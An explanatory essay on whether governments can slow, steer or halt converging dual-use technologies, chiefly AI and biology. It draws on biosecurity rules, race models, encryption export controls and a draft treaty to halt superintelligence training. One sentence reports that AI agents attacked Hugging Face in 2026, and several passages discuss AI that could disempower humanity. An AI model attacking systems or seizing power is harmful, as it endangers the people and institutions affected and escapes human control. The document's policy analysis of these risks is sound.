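# Whether governments can slow or steer converging dual-use technologies when politics rewards the short term

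## What it means to slow, steer or sequence a technology

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes with little or no change. Examples include nuclear power, research on pathogens and computer software. The term has two senses. In export-control law, it refers to goods with both civil and military uses, including software under the European Union's regulation, as EUR-Lex summarises it. A second, more moral sense contrasts benign and malign uses. It emerged after 2001, when Australian researchers accidentally made a far deadlier mouse virus, according to a contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use*. Military use is not the same as malign use. A drug for soldiers' post-traumatic stress is military and benign, while a lethal virus is of little use to an army that cannot control where it spreads. The second sense matters more for AI and biology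 because the feared misuser may be a small group or a single person.

Technology convergence combines separate fields to create abilities that none has alone. The UK government uses the term for technologies that were originally unrelated but become more closely integrated as they develop.

### The example of AI and biology

Four kinds of tool are involved, and each has an ordinary purpose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can gather scientific literature, help plan experiments and suggest why one failed. Biological design tools are AI models that learn from protein or genome data to predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. DNA synthesis companies make physical DNA from a digital sequence. Automated laboratories use robots to run experiments, sometimes for remote clients. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026)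 describes these as distinct systems that are growing more connected.

A language model makes nothing physical, a biological design tool is little help to someone who does not know what to ask of it, and a synthesis company can make only what a customer specifies. When they are connected, each supplies something another lacks, which vaccine developers want but security analysts worry about. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* attributes the risk to the combination because every layer is useful by itself and together they can turn a digital design into a physical product.

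So far AI helps much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Teran (2026) interprets the early evidence the same way in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. Some researchers think studies like the laboratory one understate the danger, and the models it tested are already old.

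Language models are a form of general-purpose AI, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors on example data. Training and using AI systems takes compute, meaning chips and processing power. Some rules set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty or a ban applies. The EU sets its threshold for models that pose "systemic risk" at 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists adversarial testing and incident reporting among the duties that apply above it.

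### Why rules written field by field leave gaps

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a brief for members of Congress, reviews the US rules one at a time. Following an ordinary project across those rules reveals the gaps.

Suppose a company builds a biological design tool. Congress has passed no law giving a regulator broad authority over AI development, so the company needs nobody's permission. A scientist then uses the tool to design new sequences. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research covers plans to make a dangerous agent, including one that a computer helped to design, but it does not cover purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, takes part. The scientist then orders DNA. A November 2026 policy requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy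 it from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. These duties apply to sellers and buyers, but not necessarily to whoever built the design tool or the AI model behind it. For laboratory work, the one overarching federal law with enforceable penalties is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins.

Each of these rules is reasonable in its own field and applies to something specific, such as an organism on a list, a planned experiment or an order for DNA. But no office oversees the whole chain. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), asks who should regulate an AI that can design DNA, and whether the law should treat it as a munition, a software product or a public health matter. The Finnish innovation fund Sitra (2025)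 also objects to divided regulation, but because it worries that Europe's sector-by-sector policies hold back useful combinations of technologies.

### Four things a government can do

Slowing a technology means making its abilities arrive later, without ending the work. American export controls on advanced biological equipment are one example. A buyer who loses access may still get the equipment by finding another source or developing it at home, but Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists points out that both routes take time and money.

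Steering means changing which uses or branches of a technology people develop, whatever the overall speed. Governments did this with emission rules that pushed car manufacturers towards cleaner vehicles while traffic went on growing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that millions of dirty cars were on the road before the clean-up began. Late steering worked there, but the article adds that it works only where the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime.

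Sequencing means arranging for protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. The closest current example is the November 2026 screening policy, which orders federal standards and tests for DNA screening as AI-designed sequences begin to strain older methods. The policy also shows how easily protective measures are delayed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) reports that the White House issued the policy 15 months after its own deadline and that it takes full force only in October 2027.

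Halting means stopping a line of work, temporarily or permanently. The July 2026 policy, which has "Stopping" in its title, targets dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Restraint is broader and covers any decision not to develop or deploy a technology that a state or company could pursue, including a decision never to begin.

The same measure can fall into more than one of these categories. The July policy halts certain experiments but only steers the life sciences as a whole. A complete halt in one country may only slow the technology worldwide if laboratories elsewhere continue. Some of the disagreement over whether governments "can stop" a technology arises because people have different categories in mind.

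### The levers

Six instruments do most of the work, and they act on different things.

| Lever | What it acts on | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | What scientists choose to study, and the conditions they accept with the money | Privately funded work |
| Licences | Who may hold a material, own a machine or begin an activity | Work that needs no licensed item |
| Bans | The activity itself | Activity that inspectors cannot find or recognise |
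| Export controls | Goods, software and know-how that cross a border | Files that anyone can send, and suppliers in other countries |
| Liability | What a company expects to pay for harm it causes | Harm that nobody can trace, or that exceeds what the company owns |
| Procurement | What a supplier must do to win public money | Suppliers with only private customers |

In practice, governments combine these approaches. The November 2026 policy links funding to procurement and enforces both with penalties. An institution that violates it can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. The Belfer Center proposes adding licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on the buyer and a record of each transfer.

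Some national rules can influence companies outside their legal jurisdiction. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Export controls, by contrast, are less effective than they used to be, because they were designed for physical goods and an AI model can be sent abroad as a file.

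Harris, Acton and Lin's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* compares nuclear, biological and information technology and finds no single approach that works for all three. Convergence adds to the difficulty because one project can now need both the controls suited to biology and those suited to software.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that has chosen how to intervene must still decide when. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

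Ignorance is probably worse where technologies combine, because studying each part separately may not reveal what they will do together. Dwyer and Brough (2025), in *Securing converged technologies*, asked 20 experts, most from cyber security, about such combinations in interviews and a workshop for the UK government. The experts relied on official lists of important technologies and struggled to name combinations that others had not already named. None proposed a combination of three or more, although the AI and biology example has four parts. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, so the results are weak evidence about experts in general.

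A technology also becomes entrenched as companies, workers and customers arrange themselves around it and gain reasons to defend it. This can happen fast with AI tools, and some of it can't be undone. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysts who made the count examined 57 leading tools closely and found that more than four in five had at least one open-source component. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), governments can't take back the copies by passing a rule later.

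History does not support a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make control of any technology hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and finds that industrial democracies have often managed it well. They did so where a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, where designers could build precaution into a few well-run systems, as in civil aviation, and where the risk came from research itself rather than from products already in use. The article's hard cases include risks with newly identified causes, risks that depend heavily on how people respond, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

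The combination of AI and biology falls on both sides of that divide. A DNA order is a physical transaction with a seller, a buyer and an address, while a general-purpose model is close to a textbook case of a diffuse, weakly defined capability. On this account, the dilemma should be much more severe for AI than for laboratory work.

Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and later writers have taken up that advice. Genus and Stirling think these writers undervalue his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. All these remedies are politically difficult because they require action before anyone has proved harm.

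### Who pays, and who benefits

Holding back a technology causes immediate losses to people who know they are affected, as when a supplier loses orders or a laboratory loses a grant. The benefit is harder to see because it consists of preventing harm. If a minister prevents an outbreak, nobody can name the people it would have killed, and the minister has no visible result to point to. Critics can always say, sometimes correctly, that the danger was imaginary.

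*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the same imbalance as a feature of the innovation itself. The benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms are delayed, diffuse and shared. A government is short-termist when it gives near-term benefits and harms more weight than their size warrants, at the expense of later ones. The imbalance alone does not prove short-termism, because a government can sensibly accept a remote harm to avoid a large and certain loss. How far elections bias governments toward the near term is an empirical question.

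Companies burdened by a rule do not always resist it. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes as a seller of synthetic DNA who wants Congress to regulate the trade. Screening costs the company money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. A binding rule would put the same burden on both. Companies that stand to lose from a rule can therefore come to support it when it also binds their rivals, but some of those rivals may be abroad, beyond its reach.

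A protection against a rare event may have to last for decades before it prevents anything, so persuading a government to adopt it once is also not enough. The July and November 2026 policies each replaced an American policy from 2024. The screening policy rests on executive authority, so a future administration can revise it, and the federal standards body's role in it depends on available funding.

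Some people think governments cannot slow a useful technology, some think they can halt a dangerous one, and others would steer and sequence technologies without trying to stop them. They disagree on three questions. Is there a material, machine or activity that officials can find and control? Will governments choose to act when the drawbacks are immediate and the benefit remains invisible? Can they maintain the restraint long enough for it to matter?

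## The case that governments cannot slow a useful technology

The view that no government can slow a useful technology is strongest when it rests on four premises:

1. Rivals will not wait, so a state that holds back gives up the lead.
2. Knowledge spreads, so nobody can keep a useful technique from others for long.
3. Banning the harm forfeits the benefit, because one technology produces both.
4. Leaders who pay for restraint will be out of office before its benefit arrives.

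These premises are different kinds of claim. If knowledge spreads, governments may try to hold a technology back and fail. If rivals won't wait, or leaders won't accept the political sacrifice, governments that could restrain it will choose not to. The premise about lost benefits is a reason not to want restraint at all.

### Proliferation as the default

The best-known source for this view is *The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, spread by default because demand attracts producers, which lowers costs and raises demand again. Carl Benz had sold only 1,709 cars by 1900, and the world now has about 2 billion combustion engines. Reading a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and under $1,000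 by 2022. People have often resisted new technologies, but demand overwhelmed them. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that competition between states, huge financial rewards and a research culture of sharing results also drive AI and synthetic biology.

The book acknowledges exceptions. Few countries have nuclear weapons because the nuclear powers worked to limit their spread and because the weapons are complex and expensive. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the book treats such cases as narrow and fragile, and none of them stopped a general-purpose technology.

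But this argument sets a demanding standard for success. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies". A government that delayed a dangerous technology by twenty years would fail that test, even though it had slowed the technology. Japan's shoguns, for example, kept out most foreign influence for more than two centuries before they gave way.

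Other proponents of this view also make claims about where technology ends up, not when it gets there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that if scientific progress continues, humanity will eventually develop every important basic capability. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argues that military and economic competition favours societies that adopt powerful technologies, although he thinks groups have more freedom over shorter periods. Even if both are right, a government could still delay a technology by a decade.

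Suleyman still argues for restraint. In late November 2026 he told the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what people intend. His advice makes sense only if builders can choose not to build.

### Rivals will not wait

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for a technology or hold back. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each state does, with A's score first.

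| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Better communication alone doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because even a state that was certain its rival would hold back would do better by racing.

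In that table, the only danger is losing. Suppose instead that if either state races, or both do, there is a 50% chance of an accident that leaves both with 0. The expected scores for racing then fall by half.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A should still race if B races, but it now prefers to hold back if B does, because 3 beats 2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is more than one in three. If the chance of an accident is only 30%, A needs to be about 78% confident that B will hold back. If the chance of an accident is below 25%, A should again race whatever B does.

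A worse accident changes the game further. Suppose it scores −4 for both states, and its chance is 50% with one racer and 70% with two, because competitors skimp on safety. A state whose rival races then expects −2 if it holds back and −2.5 if it races too, so it does better to hold back even when its rival does not.

So the premise depends heavily on how likely leaders think an accident is, and whom they expect it to hurt. Suleyman called accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission" in an interview for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). President Trump, who called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated in September 2026, presumably sees something closer to the first table. Evidence that rivals have held back together when each could have raced could overturn the premise. So could evidence that an accident would probably hurt the winner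 too, though that is hard to get before an accident happens.

### Racing to the precipice

The tables treat the chance of an accident as fixed, but in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), it depends on how much safety the competitors choose. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

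A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters. When it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

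In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
- If it was going to win anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

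The team stops cutting when the two are equal, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, the team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*) when *µ* is smaller than *en*, and zero otherwise.

The paper also derives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

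| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually mean more danger. In the simplest case, a team with many rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the risk it would run as the winner, while the reward for cutting corners is unchanged. More surprisingly, knowing where they stand can lead teams to take risks they would not take if they knew nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

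There are exceptions. Adding competitors can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. Teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

This complicates calls for openness. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that he wants leading AI companies to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". Armstrong and colleagues' model is a reason to disclose capabilities to an inspector but not to competitors, although they note that secrecy can also hinder trust.

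The model's results don't support fatalism about races, although people often cite it for that purpose. When there are five teams and none has any information, halving the enmity between them cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The paper suggests building trust, merging teams and agreeing to depart from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

The model is also very simple, with one round, no government and a strict trade-off between safety and speed. A commenter in the online discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some safety to build anything that works in the real world, and proposed adding a regulator. The model explains how sensible competitors could end up with a disaster none of them wanted, but it isn't evidence that real states behave this way.

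### Knowledge spreads: the case of encryption

The United States spent decades trying to hold back encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a well-designed system, each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the work of finding the key by trial and error.

Armies and spies had strong encryption almost to themselves until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, a method that lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted power over such research but got only a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers. According to Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019), the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that the existing rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications.

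Products were easier to control than papers. American law classed encryption as a munition, so each export needed a licence that named the customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why these controls also weakened encryption within the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a separate domestic version was expensive, so Americans often got the weaker export version too. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month.

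The government then tried to steer the technology. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the Clipper chip, which the White House proposed in 1993. The chip would give telephones strong encryption, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every key and combine the halves when an investigator had legal authority. Adoption was voluntary, and officials hoped that large government orders would make the chip standard, but hardly anyone adopted it. Only two of 320 public comments were favourable, and 80% of Americans opposed the chip in a 1994 poll. That year Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access.

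Meanwhile strong encryption was available for free. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. People posted it only on American sites, but foreign users soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge the publication.

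The administration then relaxed the controls in stages. In 1996 it took commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 1998 it allowed 56-bit keys. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or sold encryption products. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, sponsored a bill to end most controls. The administration relented that September, and in January 2000 its new rules freed most retail products regardless of key length.

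Kehl and colleagues, who advocate strong encryption, see this as a failure. Diffie and Landau also opposed the controls, yet they judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. Both readings have some merit. For much of those forty years few civilians wanted encryption, so it was easy to hold back. Once the internet created a mass market, the policy lasted less than a decade. That fits Suleyman's account of demand, but officials aimed to delay the spread of encryption, and for a long time they did. Even in 2000, only a tiny share of the world's communications were encrypted, although cost and technical difficulty were partly responsible.

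Encryption was also unusually hard to hold back. It needs no scarce material or special machine, and anyone can copy a program. Strong versions cost no more to run than weak ones. Officials couldn't separate civil from military uses, because a system that can secure a billion-dollar bank transfer can also secure a top-secret message. Volunteers in many countries wrote the software together, so there was no single manufacturer to license, and programmers abroad could add encryption to American software exported without it. The First Amendment was another obstacle, since an appeals court ruled in April 2000 that its guarantee of free speech protects source code, as EPIC's *Previous Crypto Policy News* reports.

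A published AI model shares most of these features, but training a frontier model does not, because it requires many advanced chips. Even for training, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Latest Tech Giant Calling for Slower AI Development* warns that a limit on one input pushes developers towards another, unless independent authorities update the limits faster than companies can get around them.

The claim that knowledge spreads is empirical, and it holds more for some technologies than others. It would be wrong for any technology that depends on a scarce input governments can find. The claim should also specify how long the spread takes, because a technique that spreads in two years calls for different policies than one that takes forty.

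### Banning the harm forfeits the benefit

Even if this premise is completely true, it shows only that governments should not slow a technology, or that doing so means giving up a lot, not that they cannot. People who argue about restraint often confuse these claims. Critics of a technology think they have settled the argument once they prove a ban is feasible, while its defenders think that listing the benefits shows a ban is impossible.

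The argument against delay is still serious. If a new kind of drug would save 50,000 lives a year and a government delays it by five years, 250,000 people die whom it would have saved. Nobody can name most of those people, just as nobody can name the victims of an outbreak that a government prevented. Anyone who complains that politics ignores invisible harms has to count these deaths too. Despite his warnings, Suleyman calls technology "the greatest engine of human progress in history", as quoted in Cloud Wars.

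Export controls on encryption show how much harm restricting a technology can do and how hard that harm is to measure. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force some browsers and websites back onto the weak keys that companies had built for export in the 1990s, so the policy was still making people less safe fifteen years after it ended. Kehl and colleagues credit the end of the controls with helping to start the internet economy. But online commerce was already booming by 1999, as the cr.yp.to blog (2024) points out. This suggests that the controls held back less commerce than their opponents feared, though it isn't conclusive because the rules had long been looser for financial uses.

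How much the argument weighs against restraint depends on what a government would give up. A five-year delay means losing only five years of benefits, while an irreversible catastrophe may mean losing everything. Governments can also restrict some harmful uses separately. For example, a rule against synthesising smallpox would hinder medicine far less than a rule against synthesising DNA. Evidence can show that a benefit was smaller than promised, or that a narrower rule would have kept it, but it can't determine how to weigh patients alive today against people at risk later.

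Lost benefits can still make restraint harder, because the people who lose them organise. Apple, IBM and Microsoft all joined coalitions against the Clipper chip, and companies and privacy campaigners worked together again in the fight over encryption exports. Where the losers are few or poor, this argument would give much less reason to expect a government to back down.

### Leaders leave before the benefit arrives

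A leader who restrains a technology upsets investors and workers now. If the policy works, it prevents a disaster that would have happened under a later leader. If politics rewards the short term, a government could have the means to slow a technology, and even a rival willing to slow it too, and still not act.

Encryption offers some support for this argument. Vice President Al Gore, who had championed the Clipper chip, announced the retreat from encryption controls in September 1999, while he was running for president. Diffie and Landau note that the controls antagonised Silicon Valley, whose support his campaign badly wanted. But foreign competition and pressure from Congress also pushed the government to retreat, so the election doesn't fully explain the decision.

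The preceding years suggest the opposite. The Clinton administration defended an unpopular policy through most of two terms, against the computer industry and a growing part of Congress, probably because the policy let intelligence agencies read more messages that same year. Restraint is politically easier when somebody powerful benefits from it immediately, so the premise that short-term politics works against restraint applies only where nobody powerful does.

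It also assumes that the danger is far off. For AI, that was reasonable for a long time, but it is weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. A president who expects a serious incident within a year or two has a personal reason to prevent it. This premise depends largely on whether voters would give any credit for preventing an incident, which is an empirical question.

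## The case that governments can halt a dangerous technology

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI, argues that states have often given up technologies that looked strategically valuable, and that most people never hear about it. Cars, genome sequencing and encryption are well known because they spread, and he thinks reasoning from such examples makes technology look harder to stop than it is.

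### Technologies that nobody built

Maas begins with cases of technologies that were delayed or abandoned. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments considered or began other projects and then dropped them, including radiological weapons, weather control, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

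He then argues that the list is probably too short, because a weapon that a state builds leaves behind factories, tests and sometimes victims, while one that a committee rejects leaves a memo, which may be secret. Suppose states considered 100 dangerous technologies and built 50. If historians know about all 50 of those but only 10 of the ones states declined, states will appear to have built five out of every six instead of half.

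People also misread the cases they do know about. When a state drops a promising weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the weapon could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Anyone who reasons this way can explain away every counterexample. Maas finds that in a few cases the state seems to have acted out of real concern about risk, treaty commitments, its international standing or public pressure. If he is right, factors other than technical difficulty can stop a technology, and governments can influence some of them.

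### Telling restraint from failure

The argument's weak point is that projects end for many reasons, most of which don't count as restraint. Maas acknowledges this. In some of his cases, officials apparently thought the technology wouldn't work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others, rival departments were fighting each other. A sawmill left unbuilt because of a legal misunderstanding is poor evidence that a government can knowingly give up something dangerous that it wants.

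The missing records don't clearly help him either. Engineers probably dropped many of the unrecorded projects because they were bad ideas, so a complete record could lower the share of abandoned projects that count as restraint.

An abandoned technology is better evidence that governments can halt a dangerous one if officials believed at the time that it would work and had no substitute for it, and if someone else later built it. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes seem to be fairly good evidence, because the bomb works and other states built it, although an ally's protection may have served as a substitute. Nuclear-powered aircraft seem to be weaker evidence, because Maas himself attributes their end to cost as well as risk, and missiles could do much of the same job.

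Safety rules and public opposition make a project more expensive, so even an official who cancels it to save money may be responding indirectly to the danger. A government can also raise the cost of a technology on purpose. Such cases are decent evidence that governments can stop a technology, but weaker evidence that they will choose to when it is cheap and attractive.

Maas's list refutes the claim that states never hold back. It can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many technologies belong in the total. Maas doesn't offer a rate, and he warns against treating the history as a blueprint.

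Maas also concedes that AI is a hard case. States found it easier to hold back alone when a technology took a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped when a single institution owned the work, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the features that have helped states agree to ban weapons. The lack of early products to sell probably matters most. An unfinished nuclear bomb earns no money, whereas each generation of AI models brings in revenue that helps pay for the next, so a government would have to stop a business that already has customers.

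Public dislike of AI may be growing. A poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. But people can object to a data centre near their home and still want AI.

### Slowing as an ordinary policy

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) for people who already feared that advanced AI could destroy humanity. One common response to that fear was to try to build a safe system before anyone built a dangerous one. Grace points out that people could also try to prevent the dangerous system from being built, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it would be.

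Grace's main complaint is that many researchers inconsistently make enormous efforts to solve the enormous technical problem of making a superhuman machine safe, but treat the political difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. She thinks it is far from obvious that the political problem is much harder. Asking developers to go more slowly is fairly modest compared with a plan to build a machine that could take over the world and get it right.

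This is a good reason to investigate slowing, but it doesn't show that slowing would work. A small team can solve a technical problem without anyone's permission, while slowing AI requires cooperation from companies and states that want to keep going. A company can still slow its own work, for instance by spending an extra month on safety tests, and some of Grace's readers thought companies could do much more of this without giving up their products.

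Other readers feared that slowing would backfire. If developers stop training large models while chips and methods continue to improve, their models could improve suddenly when the pause ends, leaving less time to notice problems. People in the field call this build-up of unused improvements an overhang.

### A worldwide halt on training larger models

The most concrete current programme is a draft treaty from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. By artificial superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could go on using existing models,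 but the coalition would control the training of new ones according to how much computation it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's computation threshold for models that pose systemic risk. It would rule out training new models on the scale of some already public in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

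The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, which makes a small hidden cluster a poor way to break the ban. But they would reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so such a cluster could still carry out training that should have had approval.

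Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because better methods let developers build equally capable AI with less computation. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exemptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited research. To detect violations, they would rely on interviews with these researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would also be legally awkward in the United States, like the earlier attempt to control cryptography papers.

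Governments could adopt all this in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grew. The coalition would begin with export controls on chips for states that refused to join. If it found anyone working towards superintelligence, it could impose sanctions and then disrupt the work by "other means", which could include sabotage or force.

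The halt has no fixed end and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits, the end of America's lead and new surveillance powers that governments could abuse.

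They also admit that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was "sufficiently concerned" to agree to a halt. The least supported step in their plan is the expectation that leaders will act once they understand the danger. A leader could read the same evidence and decide that the risk is small, or agree that it is serious but doubt that the other side would comply.

The gradual approach also conflicts with the plan's urgency. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research by itself. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Each year spent building trust makes it more likely that the halt will come too late to work as written.

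### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the US Congress on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between 3 September and a later release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

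The change from "match" to "exceed" matters because the earlier wording might have banned models that people already use. What the later wording covers still depends heavily on which humans regulators choose for the comparison. A frontier model may already outperform an average adult in many domains, but outperforming the best specialist in most of them is a much higher bar. The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply because nobody can safely run a conclusive test.

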